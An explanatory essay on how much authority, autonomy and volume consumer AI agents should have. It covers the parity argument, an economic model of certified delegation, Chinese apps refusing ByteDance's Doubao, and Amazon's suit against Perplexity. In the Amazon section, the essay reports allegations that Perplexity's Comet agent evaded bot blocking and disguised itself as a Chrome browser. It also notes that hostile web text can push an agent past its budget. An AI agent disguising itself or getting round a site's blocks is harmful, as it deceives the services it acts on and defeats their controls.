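# Limiting the autonomy and scale of AI agents that act on a person's behalf

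## What are delegated authority, autonomy and scale?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions as well as producing text. It uses tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card, so it can order a kettle as well as describe one. Companies now sell agents to the general public for everyday errands. Meta released one called Muse in September 2026, and OpenAI followed later that month with agents it calls dots. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of what a dot can do. It can notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or find that a shop has cut the price of a recently bought television and start a refund request once the user approves.

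These errands involve shops, accounts and government sites that were built for people. There is disagreement about whether a shop or a public office should have to deal with an agent as it would deal with the agent's user. Much of the disagreement comes from using a few words loosely, and goes away once those words are defined.

### A household agent and the parties around it

Suppose a homeowner asks an agent to lower her household's bills. Her kettle has broken, so she lets the agent spend up to $50 on a new one. She also thinks the county has overvalued her house, which raises her property tax, and she wants to appeal.

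The homeowner is the *user*, the person or organisation the agent acts for. Agency law, which deals with people who act for others, calls this party the principal. The *provider* is the company that supplies the agent and usually runs the model behind it. The *operator* is whoever configures and runs the agent in a given case, which with a consumer product is often the user. For example, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users*, a dot's user chooses which apps it can reach and sets rules for when it acts alone and when it must ask. If the homeowner's employer gave her the agent as a staff benefit and fixed its settings, the employer would be the operator. The *receiving service* is the website, platform, company or public office on which the agent acts.

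To buy the kettle, the agent opens product pages at several shops. *Introduction to agents* (Klepper and Kulikowski, 2025), a guide for web developers, describes two ways an agent can read such a page. It can take a snapshot and have a vision model pick out the buttons, or it can read the page's underlying structure as text. The agent then fills a basket and, at the checkout, either pays or stops for the homeowner's approval. The guide recommends stopping at purchases and at forms with sensitive information. Once the order is placed, the shop charges the card and posts a kettle.

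For the appeal, the agent collects recent sale prices of similar houses nearby, works out what value they support, fills in the county's form and submits it before the deadline. The receiving service is now a public office. Its staff have to read each appeal but earn nothing from it, whereas a shop earns money on each order.

Neither the shop nor the county chose this agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, notes that browser agents in general work on websites whose owners may have no relationship with the agent's developer and no way to negotiate terms.

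### Delegated authority

*Delegated authority* is the power to act for the user within the scope and time the user has granted. People who sell agents often explain it by comparing agents to human staff. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told developers they can delegate to a dot as they would to an engineer or a chief of staff.

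A human assistant holds her employer's payment card and the password to his shopping account. He tells her to buy a kettle for under $50 by Friday. This authorizes her to make one purchase, with a spending limit and a deadline. But the card would still pay for a television, and the password would still open his order history, so she can do much more than he has authorized. What the shop's staff have reason to think she is authorized to do is a separate question.

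Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked 177,436 such tools over 16 months and found that the share of downloads going to tools that change something, rather than only read it, rose from 27% to 65%. Downloads are an imperfect measure of agents' abilities, since a developer can download a payment tool and never connect a card to it. But the figures suggest a large increase in what agents could do if people let them.

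An agent may do only what its user has authorized, and the user can set those limits in the agent's instructions or through the services it uses. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) separates authentication, which confirms who someone is, from authorization, which determines what they may do. Its example is an agent that buys a flight. The traveller could paste her card details into the agent's instructions and ask it to keep to a budget. The agent would still be able to spend her whole credit line, because the budget holds only if the model follows the instruction, and hostile text on a web page may cause it not to. Alternatively, she could authorize the agent at particular booking services that store the card securely and enforce a spending limit, so the agent could not spend more than she had permitted.

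Under agency law's doctrine of apparent authority, South and colleagues explain, a principal can be responsible for acts that a reasonable outsider takes the agent to have authority for, even if the principal never granted it. This spares a shop from investigating every buyer's credentials. A shop assistant who serves a human errand-runner can see that she is not the cardholder, but software that logs in with the homeowner's password looks to the shop like the homeowner, so nobody there has reason to ask how far the delegation goes. Amazon threatened legal action against the AI company Perplexity over an agent, Comet, that did not identify itself as one. How courts will apply the doctrine to AI agents is uncertain, and South and colleagues would prefer each agent to carry a credential that the receiving service can check.

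Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) write in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* that such a check would have to establish which agent is acting and for whom, who authorised it, what it is authorised to do and for how long, and whether anyone can revoke the permission. A shared password shows, at most, whose account it is.

Amazon's own shopping assistant has delegated authority with much clearer limits. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them*, the assistant can buy an item automatically when the price falls to a level the customer has set. It uses her default card and address, and she has 24 hours to cancel. The item and the price define the scope, and the cancellation window lets her change her mind. For goods on its own site, Amazon is both the provider and the receiving service, so it can enforce these limits itself. The homeowner's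 agent has no such arrangement at a shop its provider doesn't own.

An agent can also delegate some of its authority to another agent. If the homeowner's agent asks a second agent to search for comparable house sales, the homeowner, her agent and the second agent form a *delegation chain*. The second agent should have no more authority than the search requires.

### Autonomy and scale

*Autonomy* is how much an agent decides and does without asking a person. *Scale* is the total volume of agent activity, which we can write as a product:

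scale = actions per agent × agents per person × people who use them

Either autonomy or scale can be high while the other is low. Suppose a homeowner tells her agent to lower her bills, then leaves for the summer. The agent decides that the property tax is worth disputing, picks the comparison houses, chooses a figure to argue for and submits the appeal. Its autonomy is high because it made every decision in a formal dispute with a public office, but its scale is low because it sent the county only one form.

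If she has the agent check the price of a kettle at 40 shops every ten minutes and buy nothing without her approval, it decides almost nothing but loads 5,760 pages a day. The other terms of the product can also make scale high while autonomy stays low. If 200,000 of her neighbours each read and approve one appeal that an agent drafted, each agent has low autonomy and has filed only one form this year, but the county has 200,000 appeals.

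The distinction matters because a remedy for one does little about the other. More approval prompts would not reduce the 5,760 pages, and a cap on page loads would not prevent a single badly argued appeal.

Published figures on agent use tend to measure either autonomy or scale, and it isn't always obvious which. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is mainly about autonomy. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its programming agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic calls this duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy, since a faster model does the same work in less time. Newer users let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users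 with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often (in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners), so they seem to have changed how they supervise rather than simply stopped supervising.

In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are reassuring, but Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and close to half of them were software engineering, so the sample is limited evidence about agents that spend money or file forms.

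Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, used OpenAI's own data to study its agent Codex. Weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. That growth started from a small base: fewer than 1% of people active on personal ChatGPT or Codex accounts had used Codex in the preceding 28 days. Inside OpenAI, where nobody rations usage, the median employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on the day measured. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, which requires several agents running at once. Those hours measure how long the agents ran, not how long they exercised judgment unsupervised. Outside the company, roughly two thirds of Codex users never ran two tasks at the same time in the week studied.

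Consumer agents have spread faster, if their makers' figures are right. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse in about six weeks, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). A quarter of them use it daily, according to Infobae's *Meta ve en Muse el impulsor de la superinteligencia personal* (2026). Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* reports that he told investors shopping is the most common use, at an average of $200 per purchase.

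It is unclear how much autonomy all these people want to grant. ConsumerAffairs reports that in a survey for the advertising agency Croud, 69% of Americans said they would let AI buy something without approving the individual transaction themselves. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales*, from December 2026, reports that 6% of consumers would let an agent make a purchase on its own. The gap probably comes from how the surveys worded the question, and neither number is strong evidence.

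### What "human-like limits" can mean

People often defend agents by arguing that they only do what their users could do by hand, so a website should treat them as it treats the users. Perplexity, for example, says its assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch a page for somebody, and so need not obey robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner tells automated visitors where not to go. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* records this argument and rates the autonomy of Perplexity's Comet as the highest of any agent it covers.

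*Human-like limits* are bounds that keep an agent to the permissions, pace and volume of a person doing the same task. These are three separate limits, though people conflate them. An agent with the same permissions as its user can reach her account, her card and her tax record, but nobody else's. An agent that works at the same pace loads pages about as fast as she would. If agents produce the same total volume, services receive about as much activity as people would have created without agents.

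An agent with exactly the homeowner's permissions could still send a shop a thousand requests a minute, so it can satisfy the claim about permissions and fail the one about pace. If it is slowed to one page every ten seconds, its pace is human, but it can run all day and load 8,640 pages. A person who spent twenty minutes shopping for the kettle at that speed would load 120. Even if each agent is capped at 120 pages a day, the total across all users may rise, because people who never used to compare prices now have an agent that does it daily, and homeowners who would never have bothered to appeal now do. Nobody can tell from a single agent's log whether total volume is human-like, since that depends on what people would have done without agents.

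The case for admitting agents depends heavily on which claim is meant. The claim that an agent has the same permissions as its user supports an argument about the user's rights, since the account is hers and it would be odd if she lost the use of it by getting help, but it offers the receiving service very little. The claim that an agent works at a human pace answers the complaint that one agent can strain a website. Only the claim that total volume won't rise would assure the county that its workload will stay the same, and providers are reluctant to make it. Zuckerberg expects Muse to serve "billions of people". Holding volume steady would also limit the benefit to users, because an agent that filed only the appeals people would have filed anyway would save them time but win nobody a reduction they would otherwise have missed.

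None of the three claims addresses autonomy. An agent could stay within the homeowner's permissions and work at her pace and volume, and still choose the kettle and argue the tax case without asking her anything.

### Limits on autonomy, cost and activity

An *autonomy limit* sets which decisions need a person's approval. For example, a dot finds the cheaper television but waits for its user's approval before asking for the refund. A *cost limit* caps the money or computing an agent can use, as the homeowner's $50 limit does. An *activity limit* caps a count of activity, such as requests per minute, filings per year or agents running at once. OpenAI's allowance of one dot per user at launch worked as an activity limit.

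The homeowner could set all of these limits on her own agent by requiring her approval before any filing, capping the kettle's price at $50 and allowing one appeal a year. If her 200,000 neighbours set the same limits and each filed one appeal, the county would still have 200,000 appeals to read. Limiting that number requires an *aggregate ceiling*, a limit on the combined activity of many agents, which no household can set from its own account.

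## Should an agent be allowed to do whatever its user may do?

Suppose the homeowner sets every limit she can on her agent. It uses only her account, loads pages about as fast as she would and may buy one kettle for under $50. The shop still blocks it, because the shop's terms forbid automated use of customer accounts. She could have bought the kettle herself in twenty minutes, so she may reasonably wonder why the shop has a say in how she buys it.

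### The parity argument

Her complaint rests on the idea that an agent should have parity with its user. Written out, the argument is:

1. The user may do the act herself.
2. The agent does only that act, for her, at a human pace.
3. When two ways of doing a permitted act have the same effects on everyone else, the person who may do it should choose between them.
4. Therefore the user should be free to do the act through an agent.

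People who make this argument usually leave out the premise about effects, but most of the disagreement is about whether that premise applies. A shop has no reason to care whether a customer types or dictates her order, but it would have one if the dictation software copied other customers' details to another company.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, define the right that the argument would give her. It is revocable, so she can end the agent's access at any time. It preserves identity, so she remains the account holder and the agent only represents her. It covers only what she may already do and changes only how she may do it. She gains no right to scrape the shop's catalogue or defeat its security checks. The right also differs from data portability, the right to take one's data elsewhere, since a shop could let her download her order history and still forbid an agent to place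 an order.

Accessibility is probably the strongest reason to grant such a right. A blind homeowner already shops with a screen reader, which turns the page's structure into speech. An agent that reads the same structure and then presses the button goes one step further. Someone who can't use a mouse or follow a long tax form may be unable to do the task without an agent. This more directly supports an exception for people who need help than a general right that includes people who find shopping tedious. But a shop that admitted agents only for disabled customers would have to ask them to prove a disability, which is a good reason to prefer a general rule.

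The argument from competition concerns whom an agent works for. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish platform agents, which a platform company controls and runs in its own interest, from agent advocates, which act only for their users. If a shop bans outside agents and offers its own assistant, the homeowner can delegate only to an assistant whose owner gains nothing by telling her that the kettle is $8 cheaper elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to favour the platform's own products and those of its advertisers, and to be harder for users to leave than a website because they will have learned users' habits over years.

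Admitting outside agents would weaken that hold, but an outside agent won't necessarily act in its user's interest. Kapoor and colleagues point out that OpenAI and xAI want to become platforms themselves, so the homeowner could replace one self-interested intermediary with another. They therefore want public access to computing power, capable models that platforms don't own, open standards and market regulation, as well as access for outside agents.

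### The receiving service's case

Amazon has made the fullest case against letting an agent do whatever its user may do, in the lawsuit it brought in November 2025 against Perplexity over the shopping agent Comet. *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, a legal commentary by Chaffer, sets out the allegations. Amazon alleges that Comet got round its systems for blocking bots and identified itself as Google Chrome, "covertly posing as a human customer". It says Comet also generated advertising views with no human viewer, which Amazon had to pay to filter out, and left customers' data open to attackers. Perplexity replied that Comet is the customer's authorised representative and that Amazon is trying to keep control over how people use its site.

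Zhang and Xu add reasons that apply to services generally. Agents can increase the load on a system and weaken the signals a service uses to detect fraud. They can also expose information about other people and leave those people unsure whether a person or a machine wrote a message.

These complaints rest on a claimed property right. Amazon believes that because it owns its site, it may decide who enters and how, whether or not a visitor does any damage. It is up to the federal court in California where Amazon sued, and the Ninth Circuit if the case is appealed, to decide whether US law supports that claim.

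### Which objections survive human-like limits

A human pace and volume answer the complaint about load from one agent, though not from many agents together.

Human-like limits may make the fraud problem worse. *Chiếc điện thoại phơi bày hệ sinh thái phức tạp*, an article on Chinese phone agents from the Vietnamese outlet Kenh14, describes how WeChat tracks the way people swipe, scroll, pause and pay, and treats large deviations as suspicious. This is an outsider's explanation, but it fits how fraud detection generally works. A thief who has stolen a password may also use software to operate the account. If legitimate agents behave like people, and services tolerate the small differences that remain, the thief's software becomes harder to spot.

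An agent that identified itself would remove much of this problem, but it would also be easy to block, which is why Comet's alleged disguise matters so much in the dispute. Chaffer agrees with Amazon that agents must identify themselves, and proposes that delegation should determine whom an agent acts for, while the platform's permission determines where it may act. This leaves the main question open, because Amazon complains that Comet went where Amazon had refused permission.

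Slowing an agent down doesn't answer the security objection either, because a slow agent can still follow hostile instructions hidden in a product page. People also fall for tricks, but text that deceives one copy of an agent will probably deceive many others, so a shop could face the same fraud in thousands of accounts at once.

The objection about other people's data is stronger for some accounts than for others. The homeowner's order history is mostly her own business, but her messages contain what her friends wrote to her. She may read them, and her agent has only her permissions, but if the agent runs on its provider's servers, reading a message sends a copy to a company her friends never chose. Limits on the agent's pace or volume don't change this. An agent that processed the messages on her own phone and kept no copy would be much closer to her reading them herself.

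One complaint about advertising is that advertisers pay for human attention, which agents' views don't provide. If agents identified themselves, the shop could avoid charging advertisers for those views. The other complaint is that agents ignore sponsored listings, so the shop loses influence over what people buy. 聯合新聞網's *陸AI代理熱…引爆平台生態戰 App廣告曝光、支付入口等恐被「架空」*, a Taiwanese news report, describes the same fear among Chinese app companies, which stand to lose advertising exposure, control over the order of recommendations and their position as the place where people pay.

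That loss is real, but it is a weak reason to ban agents. A customer who scrolls past every advertisement causes the same loss, and hardly anyone thinks she owes the shop her attention. If enough customers send agents, the shop may have to recover the money through higher prices or an access fee. Either would address the complaint and still let customers use agents.

The property claim still applies however the agent is limited, because it doesn't depend on what the agent does. An owner who thinks she may refuse any visitor can reject the premise that only effects on others matter. How much weight the claim deserves depends a lot on the user's alternatives. The homeowner can buy her kettle from another shop, but only one county values her house for tax, and she has nowhere else to appeal.

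So human-like limits alone are a poor basis for requiring a shop to admit an agent. They address the load from one agent, but not its identity, security or handling of data. Under a more defensible version of the parity argument, the user could choose any agent that meets standards on those points.

### Zhang and Xu's model of delegation rights

Zhang and Xu turn this conditional version into an economic model. Its three parties are the user, the agent's provider and the platform (their word for the receiving service). Each invests before the three agree how to share the benefits. The user sets up tasks, states her preferences and supervises. The provider fits its agent to the platform's pages and builds in safeguards such as activity logs. The platform spends on login systems, fraud prevention and capacity. Much of this work has little use elsewhere, and the parties can't write a contract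 that covers every later change to the agent or the site.

If *u*, *a* and *p* stand for the investments of the user, the agent's provider and the platform, then working together they produce a gross value of

V = B × u^α₁ × a^α₂ × p^α₃

where B sets the overall scale and the exponents set how much each investment matters. Because the terms multiply, more investment by one party makes the others' investments more productive. Automated use also imposes an expected cost on the platform and on third parties:

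K = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁a)

Here ρ₀ is the risk when the provider invests nothing, and ρ₁ is how effectively its investment reduces that risk.

The parties then divide V − K according to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each party the average of what it adds by joining the deal, taken over every order in which the parties could join. Each party's share therefore depends on what the others could achieve without it, which the rules on access affect.

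Under *platform control*, the platform may block any agent, so the user and provider need its agreement to produce anything. Suppose a provider spends $1 million fitting its agent to one shop's checkout. The shop can then threaten to block the agent unless the provider pays it a large share of the proceeds. The provider can't recover its $1 million by refusing, so it gives in. A provider that foresees this will invest less. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

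Under *user control*, the user has a protected right to delegate. If talks with the platform fail, she and the provider can still produce λ × B × u^α₁ × a^α₂, where λ is a fraction that measures how well the agent works without the platform's cooperation. By the Shapley formula, this fallback adds a sixth of its value to the user's share and a sixth to the provider's, and subtracts a third of its value from the platform's. The user and provider therefore have more reason to invest.

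But the provider still pays the full cost of making its agent safer, while its share of V − K gives it only a third of the benefit. The other parties get the rest, so the provider will tend to do too little to improve safety. This leaves the uncompensated harms of user control, which could include fraud, leaked data and congestion.

The model is less balanced here than the surrounding text. Platform control changes neither the provider's one-third share of the benefit from reducing risk nor the formula for K. The basic equations therefore omit the benefit of the platform vetoing a dangerous agent, which is the main reason a service would give for having a veto.

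*Certified delegation* is a rule under which a receiving service must admit agents that meet a verifiable standard and may refuse the rest. In the model, a certifier announces a maximum acceptable risk. An agent gets the protection of user control if its provider invests enough to bring K down to that level, and otherwise falls under platform control.

Zhang and Xu would require an agent to have the user's explicit and revocable authorisation, keep reliable logs, obey rate limits and collect as little data as possible. Its provider would have to accept responsibility when the agent exceeds its authority. They would certify agents task by task, so an agent certified to compare kettles couldn't buy one without separate certification, and the standard for handling a tax appeal would be stricter than for either. A platform could still suspend a certified agent in an emergency, but it would have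 to record its reasons and let the provider appeal.

Someone also has to do the certifying. Platforms know their own systems best, but a platform with a rival assistant could use safety rules to keep competitors out. A government office would have less of a conflict of interest but would probably update its rules too slowly. Where platforms and providers compete, Zhang and Xu favour independent auditors under public oversight.

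### What the simulation assumes and finds

To illustrate the model, Zhang and Xu chose exponents of 0.20 for the user, 0.30 for the provider and 0.25 for the platform. They set ρ₀ at 0.15 and λ at 0.25, which makes the fallback fairly weak. They compared the three regimes with a "first best", in which a planner chooses every investment to maximise total welfare. The units have no meaning outside the model.

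| | First best | Platform control | User control | Certified delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's investment | 1.89 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.96 |
| Total welfare | 10.90 | 8.78 | 8.99 | 9.86 |
| Welfare lost against first best | none | 19.5% | 17.5% | 9.5% |

In the simulation, user control is only slightly better than platform control, and certified delegation recovers about half of the loss. Zhang and Xu say the simulation is illustrative and doesn't estimate the effects of any real dispute. In all 14 variations they tried on their assumptions, providers invested less under platform control than under user control, and certified delegation did best in 13. This gives some reassurance about the particular numbers, but the variations keep the same basic structure, so they can't show that the structure is right.

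Putting the rounded investments back into the paper's formula gives welfare of about 8.6, 8.8 and 9.6 for the three regimes, somewhat lower than the published figures but in the same order. The theory counts the cost of running certification against it, but the list of assumptions gives no value for that cost. The standard that maximises welfare is stricter than a provider would choose to meet for its own profit, so Zhang and Xu suggest that subsidies or lower access fees may be necessary.

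A larger concern is that the simulation includes so little harm. Expected harm can never exceed 0.15, while total welfare is around 9. One version, loosely based on Amazon and Perplexity, scales the results to a market worth $50 billion a year. In that version, certification produces gains of $3.73 billion by giving providers enough confidence to make productive investments, and only $0.05 billion by lowering risk.

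When Zhang and Xu raised ρ₀ to 0.50 and assumed that a provider would put only 15% of its investment into security under user control, platform control did better than user control in about 46% of the cases they compared. Someone who thinks agents are dangerous can therefore accept the model and still prefer to let platforms decide.

The model also has no variable for the number of agents, so the risk it calculates is the same whether one homeowner files an appeal or 200,000 do. The county therefore can't use it to manage the combined load. The certification requirements include rate limits, but these apply to each agent separately.

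### How platforms have acted

Some companies ban agents outright. According to OhmyNews' *국가 표준 신원코드, 휴대폰 출고 단계부터 심는다*, a South Korean report, United Airlines forbids third-party AI agents to make bookings. Korail, South Korea's rail operator, has blocked automated agents, saying that booking should be fair. Limiting agents to a human pace wouldn't settle that concern. An agent that checks for a returned ticket once a minute all night works no faster than a person, but it will get the ticket before any passenger who is asleep.

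OhmyNews reports that Tencent, the Chinese company that owns the messaging and payment app WeChat, has agreements with the phone makers Huawei, Xiaomi, Honor, OPPO and vivo that let their agents use WeChat only through a channel Tencent has approved. Like certified delegation, this puts conditions on access, but Tencent chooses its partners, and another agent that met the same conditions would have no right to use WeChat.

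The dispute over Doubao, an AI assistant from TikTok's owner ByteDance, shows what happens when an agent is released without such an agreement. On 1 December 2025, ByteDance announced a version that could operate a phone, starting with ZTE's Nubia M153. The assistant reads the screen and simulates taps, so it can use an app without help from the app's developer.

Within days, users reported that WeChat had logged them out when Doubao tried to operate it. On 4 December, *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* (Lv, Li and Zheng) reported that two large banks' apps had also blocked automated operation. The shopping app Taobao, the payment app Alipay and the game Honor of Kings then introduced restrictions too, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025). A WeChat representative denied taking any specific action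 and said that existing security controls may have reacted (Yicai Global, *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone*, 2026).

ByteDance quickly stopped Doubao from operating WeChat, then limited its use in financial apps and competitive games. In its statement, reported by China Daily (2025), the company also called for protecting users' lawful right to use AI. Webull's *Why TikTok Owner's AI Phone Is Making China's Apps Nervous*, relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that people could still log in by hand but faced restrictions if Doubao controlled the account. Because the user, account and phone were the same in both cases, this is about as close to a pure test of the parity argument as a real dispute is likely to provide.

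ByteDance tried again in September 2026 with a consumer version and a set of rules, the Screen Automation Execution Protocol. Developers could refuse automated operation for a whole app, a page or a particular action, and Doubao would comply. When the 30-day consultation ended on 14 October, Yicai Global counted 151 apps whose developers had refused, while 快科技's *央视评豆包手机遭上百款App拒绝* (2026) counted 155. Of those 155, 66 were from Tencent and its affiliates and 23 were Alibaba's.

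The published list gives no reasons for the refusals. Tencent and Alibaba have an obvious commercial motive because they are developing their own agents. The AI companies behind DeepSeek and Kimi, which compete with Doubao, also refused. But the list includes banks and all three of China's large telecoms operators, which are less likely to have refused in order to protect a rival assistant. 최 (2026), in *'14억의 AI비서' 中 더우바오 금융 앱 제한, 계좌 사고 우려에 제동*, reports that financial companies worry about agents seeing verification codes in text messages, irreversible trades and who would be liable. By 21 October, ByteDance itself was restricting Doubao's operation of financial apps in general.

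China's industry ministry then went further than ByteDance's protocol, which let Doubao operate an app unless the developer objected. According to IT之家's *工信部加强智能体终端设备进网管理，规范终端与智能体适配*, the ministry published a notice on 6 November that requires app stores to have developers declare by electronic signature whether they consent to agents, and forbids agents from accessing apps without that consent. This is close to platform control, because the user's permission isn't enough and the summary of the notice mentions no test of whether a developer has a good reason to refuse.

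ByteDance has since tried agreed connections. 聯合新聞網's *字節跳動推出小豆搶奪個人AI入口* reports that on 24 November the company opened public testing of Xiaodou, a new assistant that links to several outside services. One of them is Amap, Alibaba's map app, which 최 lists among the apps that had refused to let Doubao operate their screens. An app's owner may evidently accept an agent through an agreed connection after refusing one that taps on the screen. But the owner also decides what the connection can do, and a shop may be reluctant to offer one that helps the homeowner find her kettle for less elsewhere.

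## What have the courts decided about agents in users' accounts?

If a shop offers no agreed connection for agents, the homeowner's agent can still log in with her password and shop in her account. The shop can try to block the agent or argue in court that the agent's provider is breaking into the shop's computers. Amazon has done both to Perplexity. Perplexity won on appeal, in what The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes as the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on whether AI agents can lawfully use online platforms for their users. But the grounds for the ruling give the homeowner much less than a right to use an agent.

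### The complaint and the March injunction

Writing for Amazon on 31 October 2025, Kaba told Perplexity to stop using Comet's agents in the Amazon store and complained that Perplexity had refused to operate them transparently (*Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued four days later. It accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

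Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and on a similar California statute. The federal act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. A company that loses at least $5,000 in a year because of such access can also sue.

Much of the factual dispute concerns the *user-agent string*, a short label that a browser sends to a website to identify itself. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require an AI agent to identify itself, for example in this label, and to keep to the public parts of the site. So an honest label would only have made Comet easier to block, because the terms would still have barred it from the homeowner's account.

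Judge Smith (2026) writes in the appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, that Amazon refused Perplexity's agents permission both before and after Comet's release. Perplexity chose not to send a label showing that the user had switched on an agent. Amazon also makes a more serious accusation, reported in Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, that the companies agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping and Perplexity later resumed it by disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the label after Amazon first managed to block the assistant. The appeals court didn't settle whether the label was missing or false, which matters because a missing label is easier to defend.

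The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, indicated in a tentative ruling that the case was close. On 9 March 2026 she granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. To get it, Amazon had to show that it would probably win, that it would probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the public interest and the balance of hardship between the companies both favoured it. Chesney found strong evidence that Comet enters accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Amazon met the $5,000 threshold by counting the hours its employees had spent building tools to detect and block Comet. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the ban never took effect, because Chesney delayed it for a week and the Ninth Circuit then put it on hold.

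### The path of a request

The appeal depended on which computer exchanges messages with Amazon's computers. Suppose the homeowner opens Comet on her laptop, logs in to Amazon and asks the assistant to buy a kettle.

1. Her browser asks Amazon's server for a page, and the server sends the page to her laptop.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers work out the next step and send an instruction back to her laptop, such as to click on a particular kettle.
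4. Her browser carries out the click, which sends a new request from her laptop to Amazon.

This repeats until she has her kettle. Perplexity's computers work out where to click, but they never contact Amazon's. Smith took the clearest description of this arrangement from a brief by EFF (2026), a digital-rights organisation that supported Perplexity, and found that Amazon and Perplexity described it the same way.

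Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at the checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the shop. Amazon answered that Safari doesn't act autonomously. It had argued earlier, according to MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025), that the agent exists on Perplexity's system and does the sending and receiving, even if it goes through the user's computer. Stockopedia reports that at the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested one could also picture the user giving Perplexity a key and Perplexity then going in. He added that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy".

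### Why the user was the one who accessed Amazon

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. The act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which Smith read as meaning a person or a company. The assistant is neither, so the court had to decide whether the user or Perplexity was accessing Amazon. Smith took the meaning of "access" from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court described it as entering a computer system or a part of one. The user enters Amazon's system through her browser. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, and Smith held that this alone doesn't count as entering. Amazon was therefore unlikely to prove the first element of its claim, and the court didn't consider the others, including whether anyone lacked authorization. The claim under California's statute failed for the same reason.

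The court was also cautious because the act is mainly a criminal statute, and judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability. If Perplexity were hacking Amazon, its users might be guilty of helping it. Smith doubted that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an AI browser.

I find no fault with that worry about users, but the argument about entry is weaker.

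If a Perplexity employee controlled the homeowner's laptop remotely and picked the kettle himself, every request would still come from her laptop, yet many people would say the employee was using Amazon's site. Smith did not rule out such a case. He left undecided whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the assistant in a way that means Perplexity itself accesses Amazon's servers, and he gave no test for how much control that would require.

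The court also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. Amazon said that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but customers who decided to use it might not blame Amazon for that. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's. This leaves open whether agents are as insecure as their critics fear.

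### Facebook v. Power Ventures

Chesney had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. It ran a promotion that rewarded users for inviting others to join, and it caused messages to go to their friends through Facebook. Power carried on after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter, and the court held it liable. The users had consented, but the court said Power needed Facebook's permission too, because Facebook stored the data on its servers.

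Power's case looks a lot like that of Perplexity's Comet. In both, users consented and the company carried on after the platform objected. Smith distinguished the cases by pointing out that the 2016 court had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook's computers. That court spent most of its analysis on authorization, a question the Perplexity panel never reached.

The panel did not overrule *Power Ventures*. If a provider does access a platform's computers, its users' consent still won't protect it once the platform has revoked permission.

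### Developments since August

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Comet "uniquely reckless", Konnath reports in *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continued in the trial court.

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit. Amazon claims that server evidence contradicted something Perplexity had told the judges (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The August ruling depends on how Comet communicates with Amazon, so the evidence could matter a great deal if it concerns that communication.

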